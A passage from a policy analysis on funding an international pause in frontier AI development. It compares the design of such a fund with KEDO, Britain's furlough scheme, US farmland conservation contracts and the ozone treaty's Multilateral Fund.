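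The unknown duration did more harm to each side's prospects. By late 2002, no reactor was finished, and the funders faced at least five more years of paying for oil, which would cost about another $400 million at recent prices. North Korea faced at least five more years of depending on annual votes by legislators who disliked the deal. Both sides had less reason to save the deal than if a reactor had been nearly finished.

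Ending the oil on a fixed date in 2003 would not have solved this problem, because North Korea would have lost its oil deliveries about five years before it got a reactor, while its plutonium plants were still intact. Tying the oil to the reactor at least protected North Korea from that gap, as long as KEDO kept paying.

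## Britain's furlough scheme and payments that decline

Britain's Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, had seven successive end dates in less than a year, whereas KEDO's oil deliveries had none. The government announced the scheme on 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown. It paid employers 80% of the usual wages of staff who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month each, so that people kept their jobs and businesses could restart quickly. Nobody knew when the closures would end, because that depended on the virus and later on vaccines, so ministers promised money for a few months at a time. They also twice lowered the state's share of the wages in planned steps. The government reversed the first reduction after two months and kept the second until the scheme closed.

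### Seven end dates

The scheme was originally due to run for three months, backdated to 1 March, according to the UK government's *Chancellor extends furlough scheme to end of June* (2020). The first scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, also assumed three months of heavy restrictions, though the OBR (2020) called this an illustration, not a forecast. *Doing more of what it takes* (2020), by the Resolution Foundation think tank, already modelled six months as well as three.

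The Treasury kept its early cost estimates private, according to City A.M.'s *Furlough*. The spring 2020 figures in the table come from the OBR. Most of the later figures are internal forecasts by HMRC, the tax authority that ran the scheme. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) made these forecasts public.

| Announced | New end date | Official estimate at about that time |
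|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2020 | 31 May 2020 | £42bn for three months |
| 17 April 2020 | 30 June 2020 | £49bn in total |
| 12 May 2020 | 31 October 2020 | About £84bn in total |
| 31 October 2020 | 2 December 2020 | £10.8bn for November and December |
| 5 November 2020 | 31 March 2021 | Same forecast |
| 17 December 2020 | 30 April 2021 | £5.8bn for January to March, £2.7bn for April |
| March 2021 | 30 September 2021 | £6.9bn for May to September |

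The £42 billion figure comes from a news report republished by BusinessDay, which also says it was far above the Treasury's original estimate. The £84 billion figure, from City A.M.'s *Job retention scheme could cost £84bn, says UK budget watchdog*, is £63 billion up to the end of July plus £21 billion for the next three months, assuming those months would cost half as much. The amounts for April and for May to September 2021 come from the OBR's *Policy measures*.

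Furlough cost about £70 billion in total, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023). It lasted 19 months, more than six times as long as first planned, but cost only two-thirds more than the £42 billion estimate. At the estimated rate of £14 billion a month, 19 months would have cost £266 billion.

Far fewer people stayed on furlough than forecasters expected. The number of jobs covered peaked at 8.9 million in May 2020, about 30% of those eligible, as the OBR had assumed. By the end of July it was down to about five million. In October, the OBR still forecast that the scheme would cost £54.5 billion up to its planned closure, but employers eventually claimed £43.3 billion for that period. Canadian officials had underestimated both the length of the cod closure and the number of people they would have to pay. British forecasters also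 underestimated length, but they overestimated how many people would stay on furlough, and the effect of this on the total cost more than offset that of the first error.

Forecasting a few months ahead was also hard. On 14 December 2020, HMRC expected to spend £5.8 billion between January and March. Another lockdown followed, and it spent £11.8 billion. In February, it forecast £15.4 billion for April to September but spent £8.6 billion.

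The government promised furlough support for short periods, so it was never committed more than about seven months ahead. The amount it might have to pay was still open-ended, because any eligible employer could claim for as many eligible staff as it furloughed.

### Why one reduction failed and the other held

The government began moving furlough costs to employers in August 2020, when they had to start covering national insurance and pension contributions for furloughed staff. The state's share of wages then fell from 80% to 70% in September and 60% in October, and employers had to make up the difference so that workers still received 80%. For a full-time worker on £28,000 a year who did no work, the employer's monthly cost rose from nothing in July to £197 in August, £430 in September and £664 in October.

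A cheaper programme, the Job Support Scheme, was to take over on 1 November. Under the main version, a person would have had to work at least 20% of normal hours, and the state would have paid 61.67% of wages for hours not worked, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The government had also promised employers £1,000 for each furloughed worker they brought back and kept until January, which Eurofound reports could have cost £9 billion.

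For weeks, ministers insisted that furlough would end on 31 October. Irwin Mitchell's *Furlough scheme extended as England gets ready to go into another national* (2020), a law firm's note to employers, records that the prime minister extended it only hours before the deadline. Officials had issued guidance on the replacement scheme that same day. With a second lockdown coming, the government postponed the replacement scheme and the bonus. It also raised the state's share of wages back to 80%, where it stayed for eight months.

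The second reduction began in July 2021, when the state's share fell to 70%. It fell to 60% in August, and the scheme closed on 30 September as announced.

The main difference was whether businesses were closed. In October 2020, the government was about to shut them again, and keeping to its plan would have meant charging employers more for staff it was forbidding them to use. By July 2021, everything except international travel had reopened. The later timetable also left more room for error, because the final end date fell well after the important restrictions had gone. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, had said in November 2020 that the economic effects lasted much longer than the restrictions (South East LEP's *Furlough scheme extended to March 2021*).

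The 2021 reduction is therefore weak evidence on whether a government can keep cutting payments while a halt continues. Ministers did not have to choose between the published schedule and a new lockdown that year. The only time they did face that choice, they dropped the schedule within a day.

The British government also had an unusually strong reason to keep paying. It had ordered the closures itself, and furlough was partly meant to help people comply with the lockdown. A state paying into an AI fund might have much less influence over how long the halt lasted and less to lose at home if recipients stopped cooperating.

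Most of the cost of the reversal came from extending the scheme rather than from restoring the 80% share. HMRC spent nearly £24 billion between November 2020 and June 2021. A 60% share would still have cost about £18 billion, a saving of about £6 billion, if employers had furloughed the same number of people, although they would probably have dismissed some of them instead.

The reversal gave employers reason to doubt official end dates. A firm that believed the October deadline and dismissed its idle staff lost people it could have kept on furlough, claiming 80% of their wages until the following summer. When officials considered redesigning the scheme in December, they counted claimants' existing expectations among the reasons to wait until at least March.

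### Who left furlough as the state's share fell

Most people who left furlough in 2020 did so before the state's share of wages fell. The number of jobs covered dropped by almost four million between May and the end of July, while employers were paying nothing. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) cites a mid-September survey of employers that found about 9% of the workforce still on furlough. The UK government's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme* (2020) reports claims data showing 8% of eligible jobs on furlough on 31 October. The two measures are not quite comparable, but they show no sign of a large return to work as employers' costs rose. New local restrictions from 12 October may have kept some people at home.

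There are better figures for 2021:

| Month | State's share of wages | Eligible jobs on furlough | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 14.8% | £3.7bn |
| April | 80% | 12.1% | £2.7bn |
| May | 80% | 8.5% | £1.9bn |
| June | 80% | 6.6% | £1.4bn |
| July | 70% | 5.5% | £1.1bn |
| August | 60% | 4.7% | £0.8bn |
| September | 60% | 4.0% | £0.7bn |

The share of jobs on furlough fell by 55% in the three months before the reduction in payments and by 39% in the three months after it. Reopening evidently did more than the lower payments to bring people back to work.

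The lower payments may still have had an effect. The people who were easiest to bring back to work had left the scheme by July, so the number on furlough might have fallen even more slowly if the payment had stayed at 80%. Employers had also known about the reduction since March, and some may have recalled staff early because of it. No comparable group of employers kept the full payment, so the data cannot separate these effects. The direct saving was small. Paying 80% to the same people from July to September would have cost about £0.7 billion more, or 1% of the scheme's total cost.

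About 1.16 million jobs were still on furlough when the scheme closed. The OBR's *What happened to furloughed employees after the CJRS closed* followed 894,300 of the employees in those jobs. By January 2022, 19.2% had left the employer that furloughed them, compared with 7.6% of other employees. Almost nobody in the furloughed group had changed jobs over the summer, so most of the gap was a backlog of ordinary job changes. Counting from May instead of September reduces the gap to 2.6 percentage points. In January, 90% of those still on furlough at the end were on a payroll, with either the same employer or a different one.

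In March 2021 the OBR expected unemployment to peak at 6.5% at the end of the year (OBR's *Overview of the March 2021 Economic and fiscal outlook* (2021)). By November, unemployment was below its pre-pandemic level.

The losses fell mostly on the lowest paid. In the simple comparison from September, their extra risk of leaving their employer was more than 11 times that of the highest paid. The OBR suggests that firms had kept some of these workers on furlough because it cost little, even when their jobs had no future. A declining schedule is meant to discourage this, but employers had little to pay while the government still covered 60% of a small wage.

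### Why unemployment benefits often decline

Economists have a well-developed argument for reducing payments over time. In *The Optimal Payment of Unemployment Insurance Benefits over Time*, Steven Shavell and Laurence Weiss (1979) asked how best to spread a fixed budget over a spell of unemployment. Suppose a person has no savings, cannot borrow, and will find work sooner by searching harder. Promising money for the sixth month weakens the incentive to search in each of the first five, because the person must stay unemployed to collect it. Money paid in the first month doesn't have this effect, because no search comes before it. Moving some of the budget from later months to earlier ones therefore shortens unemployment, so the best schedule pays less over time.

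In *Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (1997), Hugo Hopenhayn and Juan Pablo Nicolini let the insurer also tax people once they find work. In their best contract, benefits fall throughout the spell of unemployment, and the later tax generally rises with the spell's length. The tax gives people another reason to find work sooner, so benefits can fall less and people are less likely to be destitute while still looking.

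Both results require that recipients can affect how long they need support and that the insurer cannot directly observe how hard they try. Shavell and Weiss also found that when searching for work does not change how long someone needs support, the best schedule for a person without savings is flat, because there is no effort to encourage and a steady income is better for the recipient than an uneven one. A person with savings should receive more of the money later, after the savings have run down.

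### When recipients cannot end the halt

Employers could not shorten a British lockdown, but they could decide how many staff to bring back once the rules allowed it. They had more discretion from July 2020, when staff could work part-time while furloughed for their remaining hours. Under the theory, payments should therefore stay flat during a lockdown and decline after reopening. British policy roughly followed this pattern, although the government arrived at it by abandoning its first timetable.

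No single state could produce a scientific consensus on safety or complete the alignment research by itself during an AI halt, which is a reason to keep its payments flat. But a state could reduce its own need for compensation by moving engineers, data centres and investment into other work. It could also pay for safety research, but every member would share the benefit, so each would have only a weak reason to pay.

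A state can also respond to falling payments by pressing for a lenient reading of the criteria for lifting the halt, or by leaving the halt. Neither response has a good parallel in unemployment insurance. An insurer wants people to leave unemployment, but the fund exists partly to keep states in the halt, and falling payments make staying less attractive every year.

In the earlier case, the criteria take ten years to meet on average, the yearly breakdown rate is about 0.07, and the halt has a 59% chance of ending in success. If payments start at $10 billion and fall by about 10% a year, the expected bill is $33 billion. If resentment over the shrinking payments doubles the breakdown rate, the chance of success falls to 42%. The expected bill also falls, to $27 billion, so a treasury that looked only at the bill would record a saving of $6 billion.

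Declining payments would, however, gradually remove an overpaid state's reason to prolong the pause. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk that states will leave depends on whether the initial payments were too generous or too small.

### What a declining schedule costs

If the yearly payment c falls at a constant rate d, it is c × e^(−dt) after t years. The decline therefore works like an addition to the discount rate r and the ending rate λ, and the base formula for the expected bill, c/(r+λ), becomes:

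c/(r+λ+d)

To find the most that the funder can owe, suppose that the halt never ends. Then λ is zero, and the total is:

c/(r+d)

This is the liability ceiling in present value. The undiscounted cash ceiling is c/d. The next table uses the same illustrative first-year rate of $10 billion, discount rate of 3% and ending rate of 0.2.

| Rate of decline, d | Yearly payment after 10 years | Expected bill | Present value if the halt never ends | Cash limit |
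|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10bn | $43bn | $333bn | None |
| 5% | $6.1bn | $36bn | $125bn | $200bn |
| 10% | $3.7bn | $30bn | $77bn | $100bn |
| 20% | $1.4bn | $23bn | $43bn | $50bn |

Reducing payments each year lowers the bill for an endless halt much more than the expected bill. If payments fall by 10% a year, the expected bill drops by 30% and the bill for an endless halt by 77%, because most of the cost of an endless halt with flat payments comes in distant years, when the decline has cut payments the most. If payments fall by 20% a year (bottom row), $43 billion would fund them forever, whereas the same sum would fund flat payments for less than five years.

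A declining schedule also largely prevents the forecast from rising. When experts were evenly divided between a short halt and a long one, the expected remaining bill for flat payments rose from $72 billion to $115 billion after five years. If payments fall by 10% a year, the expected bill starts at $36 billion, barely changes for two years, and falls to $31 billion after five. The funder still learns that the halt will probably be long, but each remaining year costs less. A finance minister would find that easier to defend, and the funder would have less reason to quit.

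All of this assumes the funder keeps to the schedule. Suppose instead that payments fall at 10% a year for three years and the funder then restores the full $10 billion for the rest of the halt, much as Britain restored the 80% share. The expected bill rises from $30 billion to $41 billion, and the bill for an endless halt from $77 billion to $329 billion, almost as much as if payments had never declined.

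Recipients who expect the funder to reverse the cuts will behave as though payments were flat, so the funder loses the incentive effect even before it reverses them. If the reversal never comes, these recipients may be unprepared for the lower payments. A treaty could make reversals harder by requiring every funder to agree to an increase. This would protect the ceiling, but it would also prevent a justified increase if the halt turned out to be far more harmful than expected.

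### If losses grow while payments shrink

The most serious objection to declining payments is that a state's losses may grow during a halt, because AI would have kept improving without it. Suppose the loss starts at $10 billion a year and grows by 10% a year, while payments start at the same level and fall by 10% a year. After five years, the payment covers 37% of that year's loss, and after ten years only 14%. Averaged over all possible lengths of the halt, the fund pays $30 billion towards a loss of $77 billion. Recipients bear the rest, and their share is largest in long halts, when they most need help.

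The argument for declining payments is that losses shrink as engineers find other work and investors move their money, and that some of the loss is only a delay. But adaptation can be slow, as it was under the cod moratorium, when most recipients had still not left the groundfish industry after four years. British workers returned quickly mainly because their old jobs reopened, and frontier AI jobs would not reopen during a halt.

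A funder could also pay more at the beginning. If payments started at $14.3 billion a year and fell by 10% a year, the expected bill would be $43 billion, the same as for a flat $10 billion a year. Recipients would get more than the flat rate for about three years and seven months, and could invest the difference in new industries or save it. If the halt never ended, the present value of the payments would be $110 billion, still a third of the figure for the flat schedule. But a recipient that had already received most of its money would lose less by quitting the pause.

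The decline could also stop at a floor. If the payment fell 10% a year until it reached $2 billion, after about 16 years, the present value of an endless commitment would be $109 billion instead of $77 billion without the floor. Recipients would always have something to lose by leaving, but the total cash the funder might pay would no longer have a limit.

Payments could instead depend on measured losses. The National Audit Office thinks Britain should have done more of this. In the separate scheme for self-employed people, the last grant in 2021 depended on how far a person's turnover had fallen. Fewer people claimed, and the grant cost £2.5 billion less than it would have at the previous rate of take-up, although the economy's reopening explains some of the difference. For furlough, officials preferred to reduce payments for everyone because they lacked timely and reliable data on each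 firm. An AI fund would have even worse data, since the losses would come from models that nobody had trained.

Finally, payments could begin to decline when officials relax the halt, rather than on a date fixed at the start. Recipients would get the full amount while they could do nothing to restart, and less as they regained the ability to earn. This option fits the theory best and is close to what happened in Britain in 2021. But the funder's total cost would have no ceiling, because payments would stay at $10 billion a year until somebody decided that the criteria for lifting the halt were at least partly met.

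## US farmland contracts that expire after 10 to 15 years

A funder can also limit its bill by paying for restraint for a fixed term and then deciding whether to renew. The US Department of Agriculture has done this with farmland since 1985. Under its Conservation Reserve Program, landowners stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land for 10 to 15 years in return for a yearly rent. The programme is meant to reduce soil erosion, keep rivers cleaner and provide habitat for wildlife. These goals have no end date, so they still apply when a contract expires.

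### How the contracts work

Owners have enrolled most of the land through general sign-ups, which are auctions. *The Fate of Land in Expiring Conservation Reserve Program Contracts, 2013-16* (Bigelow, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each owner names a rent and proposes a cover such as native grass or trees. Officials accept the offers that score best on environmental benefit and price. Owners of especially valuable land, such as strips beside streams, can instead enrol through a continuous sign-up at a rent the government sets. A third type of contract, created in 2014, pays ranchers a low rent to preserve grassland while still grazing it.

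An owner who breaks a contract must usually repay all the rent received, with interest. The average rent for general sign-up land was about $58 an acre in March 2026, according to the Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program Monthly Summary* (2026). At that rent, an owner who left after nine years of a ten-year contract would owe about $520 an acre plus interest. Once the contract ended a year later, the owner could plough the land and owe nothing. An AI fund could use the same clause, so that a state receiving $10 billion a year would owe $40 billion if it restarted frontier development after four years. But a fund would struggle to collect from a state that had just left a treaty, whereas the US government can take a farmer to court.

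The fixed term also limits what the government can owe. Rents came to $1.84 billion a year in March 2026. Even if every contract had 15 years left, the government would owe $27.6 billion in rent, excluding a small pilot scheme with 30-year contracts.

The agriculture department can waive the penalty for leaving a contract early, and owners have the most reason to ask when crop prices are high. In 2007, as demand for biofuel pushed prices up, the agriculture secretary, Mike Johanns, refused to release owners early. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted grain supplies, the department let owners in the last year of their contracts leave a few months early without repaying anything. Recipients of AI compensation would probably press for the same concession when AI looked most profitable.

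### What happened to the land

Enrolment peaked in 2007 and then fell for more than a decade. DTN's *USDA Wraps Up Competitive CRP Signup* (2026) dates the end of the decline to 2021. The recovery since then consists of grazing land:

| Date | Total acres | Grassland contracts | Other land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 36.7m | None | 36.7m |
| September 2012 | 29.5m | None | 29.5m |
| July 2019 | 22.3m | 0.9m | 21.4m |
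| March 2026 | 26.2m | 10.3m | 15.9m |

Between 2019 and 2026 the total area under contract rose by almost four million acres, but the land that owners had stopped farming shrank by more than five million. Grassland contracts may still stop some owners from ploughing, but owners can qualify without having grown crops on the land. The number of states in an AI halt could be misleading in the same way if the fund signed up many states that had no frontier AI but lost one that did.

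Bigelow and colleagues followed most of the 8.1 million acres in contracts that expired between 2013 and 2016. Owners re-enrolled 36% of this land and put 51% into crop production within one to four years. Most of the rest stayed under grass or trees. Of the land that left the programme, 79% went into crops, according to a corrected figure in the Economic Research Service's *In Recent Years, Most Expiring Land in the Conservation Reserve Program Returned* (2020).

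Owners were much more likely to plant crops again where the change was easy to reverse. They put only 13% of the tree-covered land leaving the program into annual crops, but 65% of the wetland. Some benefits outlast a contract. A streamside strip stops filtering water once an owner ploughs it, but the soil it kept from eroding is still there. Safety research completed during an AI pause would likewise remain useful after the pause expired. Bigelow and colleagues also cite evidence that rested soil becomes more productive, which makes owners more likely to farm it again. Computing power that accumulates during an AI pause could have a similar effect.

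Some of the rent probably pays owners not to farm land they would have left unfarmed anyway. In the 2016 general sign-up, officials rejected about 82% of the acres offered, a record. Rosenberg, Pratt and colleagues (2024), in *Land use of rejected, enrolled, and expiring fields*, found that only 37.7% of the rejected land was in crops over the next three years. Another 15.7% entered the programme through the continuous sign-up, and much of the rest was grassland, forage or idle. These figures show that an owner's offer to stop farming is poor evidence that the owner would otherwise have farmed. They don't give the share of rent that was wasted, because the rejected land may have differed from the land officials accepted.

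### Crop prices or the legal cap?

Farm bills, the laws that renew US agricultural programmes every few years, cap the number of acres the programme can hold. Congress lowered this cap in 2008 and again in 2014, each time after crop prices had spiked, and raised it in 2018. High prices therefore reduced enrolment both by giving owners more reason to leave and by leading Congress to lower the cap.

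The next table combines corn prices and study results that Bigelow and colleagues report. The results come from their own work and two earlier studies. The periods for prices and contracts do not match exactly.

| Contracts expired | Share of the land that returned to crops | Average corn price per bushel, 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 16% | $2.96 (1998–2007) |
| 2007–11 | 60% | $5.70 (2009–12) |
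| 2013–16 | 51% | $3.83 (2014–17) |

In the bottom row, half the expiring land went back to crops even though corn was about a third cheaper than in 2009–12, so prices alone don't explain the result. Re-enrolment had become much harder, because the department held only two general sign-ups in those four years and rejected most offers in the second.

In 2013, when both general and continuous sign-ups were open, owners re-enrolled 45% of expiring general land and 46% of expiring continuous land. In 2014 the department held no general sign-up, and the rate for general land fell to 23% while the rate for continuous land stayed at 46%. Both groups of owners faced the same crop prices, so the lack of a general sign-up probably caused most of the fall. This is good evidence but not proof, because the groups owned different kinds of land.

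Hendricks and Er (2018), whose study Bigelow and colleagues summarise, argue that the cap was also how biofuel policy expanded US cropland. On their account, biofuel demand raised crop prices, high prices led Congress to shrink the programme, and farmers ploughed the land it released.

Bigelow and colleagues cite two other studies that estimated how much land would return to crops. One estimated that owners would return about 30% of the land in the programme in 2010 to crops at that year's prices if they were free to leave. The other, using contracts that expired in the 1990s, estimated that 58% would go back to crops if the government ended the programme. Prices differed between the two periods, but the gap suggests that many owners would have stayed for as long as the payments continued.

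When a contract expires, both the funder and the recipient are free to leave, and with the farmland contracts the funder's choices mattered at least as much as the recipients'. An AI fund should expect similar pressure at renewal. If AI looked more valuable than it had five years earlier, recipients would ask for more money just as the funders' voters became less willing to forgo AI.

### Contracts that end together

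Many contracts expire at the same time because they were signed at the same time. A large group of the first contracts ran out in 1997, and ten-year contracts signed that year would end in 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2007) counted 16 million acres under contracts due to expire in 2007 alone, more than two-fifths of the programme, and 28 million from 2007 to 2010.

Before the deadline, the department asked the public whether it should stagger the expiry dates or make owners compete for new contracts, according to a hearing of the U.S. Senate (2006). Competition might have replaced weak land with better land, but it would also have left millions of acres without a contract if officials fell behind. In 2006, the department chose a mixture of the two. It ranked the expiring contracts by environmental score, divided them into fifths and offered each group a different term:

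| Environmental score | Offer |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | New contract for 10 or 15 years |
| Second | Extension of 5 years |
| Third | Extension of 4 years |
| Fourth | Extension of 3 years |
| Lowest | Extension of 2 years |

Wayne Hammon, who ran the agency's Idaho office, explained in *CRP extensions offered on 2007 contracts* (2006) that the aim was to have a few contracts end each year instead of all at once. Owners accepted the offers for 23.3 million of the 27.7 million eligible acres. The largest expiry in the following decade was 6.5 million acres in 2012, when the five-year extensions of the 2007 contracts ran out. Corn prices reached a record that same year. The government had reduced the number of acres expiring at once, but it could not control crop prices when the contracts ended.

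Contract expiry dates are now bunched again. The Farm Service Agency lists contracts on fewer than 0.4 million acres as due to expire in each of 2028 and 2029, followed by contracts on 9.5 million acres between 2030 and 2032, over a third of the programme's land.

Staggered expiry dates suit farmland because one farmer's departure barely reduces the benefits from everyone else's land. An AI halt could fail if a single leading state left. If five such states each have a 90% chance of renewing and decide independently, the chance that all five renew is 59%, whether they decide on the same day or one at a time over five years. If they usually respond to the same news, a common date is safer for a halt that needs all of them, because they will tend to renew together. Finke's proposed five-year AI agreement would give its members a common date.

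A common expiry date would still be risky for a fund that had to negotiate every contract in the same month. The fund could reduce the risk by starting talks two or three years before expiry, roughly as the department did with the contracts ending after 2007.

### When the programme's own authority lapses

The department's power to sign contracts also expires. The 2018 farm bill authorised the programme until 2023, and Congress then extended the law three times, according to JC Post's *Farm Bill expiration leaves CRP in limbo* (2026). The last extension ended on 30 September 2026. A temporary budget kept the government open until 11 December but did not renew the programme's authority, and KMJ's *Farm Bill Expiration Halts New CRP Enrollment* (2026) reports that new enrolment stopped.

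Payments under existing contracts continued, so owners partway through a contract lost nothing. At the beginning of December, two months after the lapse, the department was issuing about $1.8 billion in rent for 2026, according to The Sentinel's *Conservation program payments issued by USDA* (2026). Owners who wanted to join, or whose contracts were about to end, had to wait for Congress to act.

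On 6 December, the agriculture committee leaders released the agreed text of a new farm bill (Reuters, *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text*, 2026). The bill would extend the main farm programmes through 2031, and Congress had until 11 December to pass it with a spending package (Cameron, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, 2026). Earlier House and Senate bills had both kept the Conservation Reserve Program's cap at 27 million acres.

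Owners were still interested in enrolling land. Contracts on nearly 1.5 million acres were due to expire on the day the authority lapsed, and the Farm Service Agency's *USDA Accepts 2.2 Million Acres Through 2026 Conservation Reserve Program Enrollment* (2026) reports that owners had offered to re-enrol 982,000 of them, about two-thirds. Including new land, owners offered almost 2.5 million acres, but the cap left room for only 2.2 million.

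American landowners got their rent during a lapse because the government had already committed to pay for the full term of each contract. North Korea's oil arrived late when Congress and other funders did not provide enough money each year. If an AI fund copied the farmland arrangement, legislators could argue for years about whether to sign new contracts without interrupting payments under the current ones, although a state whose contract ended during the argument would have no protection.

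### Renting compared with buying

At the 3% discount rate used earlier, ten years of rent at $58 an acre has a present value of about $500, while the same rent forever is worth about $1,900. Renting for ten years therefore costs roughly a quarter as much as buying permanent restraint at the same yearly price. The US government rents land and also buys easements, which are legal restrictions on how an owner may use land, often permanent and binding on later owners. The agreed farm bill, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), covers both.

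In *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), the economist Bård Harstad studies why buyers often fail to pay for conservation even when both sides would gain. He considers an owner who is tempted to cut down a forest and a buyer who would benefit more from keeping it. If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, the owner leaves the forest standing, but then the buyer has no reason to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner cuts it down. Neither always paying nor never paying is stable, so each side acts unpredictably and the owner sometimes cuts the forest before a sale.

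In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, suppose that cutting the forest is worth $10 billion to the owner, keeping it forever is worth $30 billion to the buyer, and they would split the gain equally at a price of $20 billion. Both discount at 3% a year.

1. The owner is willing to wait only if the chance of a sale is high enough. At a rate of 3% a year, waiting for $20 billion is worth exactly the $10 billion available from cutting now.
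2. The buyer is willing to pay only if the danger of cutting is high enough. At a rate of 6% a year, buying now and waiting are each worth $10 billion to the buyer.
3. With sales at a rate of 3% and cutting at 6%, the forest has a one in three chance of surviving.

If the forest is worth $50 billion to the buyer, the price rises to $30 billion. The owner will now wait for a smaller chance of a sale, 1.5% a year, and the buyer gives in only if the rate of cutting is at least 4.5%. The chance of survival falls to one in four. This matches the surprising finding in Harstad's (2011) working paper that conservation is less likely when it is more valuable.

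Leasing has the same problem, since a buyer will not rent what the owner is already conserving without payment. Harstad finds that leasing is still better than buying when the owner would gain a lot from consumption and protecting a purchase would be expensive for the buyer. The farmland programme avoids much of the problem because thousands of owners compete in sign-ups with deadlines. Farmers can also return ploughed land to grass later, which is easier than restoring an old forest after it has been cut.

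An AI halt would meet both of Harstad's conditions for leasing. States expect large gains from frontier AI, and a funder that had paid in advance would need costly inspections and a way to punish a state that restarted. A purchase would also cover years in which nobody needed the halt. At $10 billion a year, permanent restraint would cost $333 billion today, even if researchers met the lifting criteria in the fourth year. The parties could agree on a smaller single payment for restraint until the criteria were met, but the recipient would then have all the money with years of its promise still to keep.

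Under a five-year lease, the funder could owe at most $50 billion in cash and could stop paying a state that cheated. But it would have to negotiate a new price at the end. If a recipient's losses grew by 10% a year, the rent needed to cover them would be about 61% higher after five years. A recipient might also build data centres before the talks to make its threat to restart more convincing, and a state with no frontier AI might start a programme to get paid to stop.

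If an owner asks for too much, the department can accept a cheaper offer from someone else, and since 2018 the law has limited general sign-up rents to 85% of the average local rent. An AI fund could not replace the United States or China with a cheaper bidder, and there is no rental market from which to calculate a fair price for a year without frontier AI.

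## The ozone fund and its three-year budgets

The farmland programme limits what the US government owes by giving each contract an expiry date. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, recipients' obligations last for decades, but funders decide how much to pay for only three years at a time. The treaty required developing countries to phase out these chemicals, which industry used in refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. In 1990 the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of the phase-out, without fixing a total.

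By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The report is by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's technical advisory body.

The Fund pays "incremental costs", the costs a country bears only because of the treaty, such as converting factories, paying for patents, training staff and retiring equipment early. It pays recipients to move to something else, whereas Canada's cod payments supported people who were mostly waiting to go back to fishing.

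### One budget cycle

The latest cycle began in November 2025, when the members asked TEAP to estimate what the Fund would need for 2027–2029. They told it to base the estimate on what each country must do to comply, independently of the Fund's own business plan. They also wanted it to use the costs of past projects as well as the maximum rates the Fund allows. In May 2026, TEAP's task force estimated the need at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion.

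Delegates discussed the estimate in Bangkok in July. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on the amounts countries actually use. The US delegation called the scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the needs TEAP had identified. The delegates sent TEAP a list of changes, and TEAP lowered its range by about 4%, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026).

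The members then negotiated the budget in Kigali, finishing in the early hours of Saturday, 7 November. The Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings, reports that they agreed on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. The total is 57% of the low end of TEAP's revised range and 41% of the high end.

Developed countries divide the new contributions according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22%. The largest contributor will therefore owe at most about $79 million for the three years. Countries can pay in cash, with promissory notes (written promises to pay later) or by running projects directly with a recipient. Since 2000, the members have fixed exchange rates for each round, so a contributor that pays in its own currency knows what it will owe, and the Fund bears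 the risk that the currency will lose value.

An executive committee decides which projects to pay for. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each, and a contested decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. At one meeting in July 2026, the committee approved $111 million of work, covering 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

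### Thirteen budgets

The table combines TEAP's figures for past rounds with the 2026 decision.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $240m | None | $240m |
| 1994–1996 | $455m | $55m | $510m |
| 1997–1999 | $466m | $74m | $540m |
| 2000–2002 | $440m | $36m | $476m |
| 2003–2005 | $474m | $99m | $573m |
| 2006–2008 | $400m | $70m | $470m |
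| 2009–2011 | $400m | $90m | $490m |
| 2012–2014 | $400m | $50m | $450m |
| 2015–2017 | $438m | $70m | $508m |
| 2018–2020 | $500m | $40m | $540m |
| 2021–2023 | $475m | $65m | $540m |
| 2024–2026 | $526m | $439m | $965m |
| 2027–2029 | $360m | $335m | $695m |

From 1994 to 2026, the funders agreed to contribute about $150 million a year on average in new money, and no round was far from that rate. A finance ministry could predict its next contribution fairly well even though nobody knew the final total. The $360 million for 2027–2029 is the smallest sum since the first round, even before allowing for inflation.

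The last column counts some money more than once, because any money left over from one round appears again in the next. The column totals about $7.0 billion, but new contributions are only $5.6 billion.

Most of the increase in the 2024–2026 budget came from carried-over money. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes this money mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of it was probably older, since the members had decided to hold $246 million due in 2018–2020 for use after 2023.

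### Why the budget was so far below the estimate

Over half the width of TEAP's May range came from the timing of payments to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants. The task force used two payment schedules. The faster one required $970 million to $1,053 million in 2027–2029, and the slower one $702 million to $781 million. Both came to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion over the nine years to 2035. Funders could therefore lower the 2027–2029 bill by about $270 million by choosing the slower schedule, but without reducing the nine-year total.

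The assumed cost of each project also widened the range. TEAP estimated that phasing out the remaining use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of refrigerants, would cost $549 million in 2027–2029 at the Fund's maximum rates. At the average cost of past projects, it would cost $428 million, 22% less.

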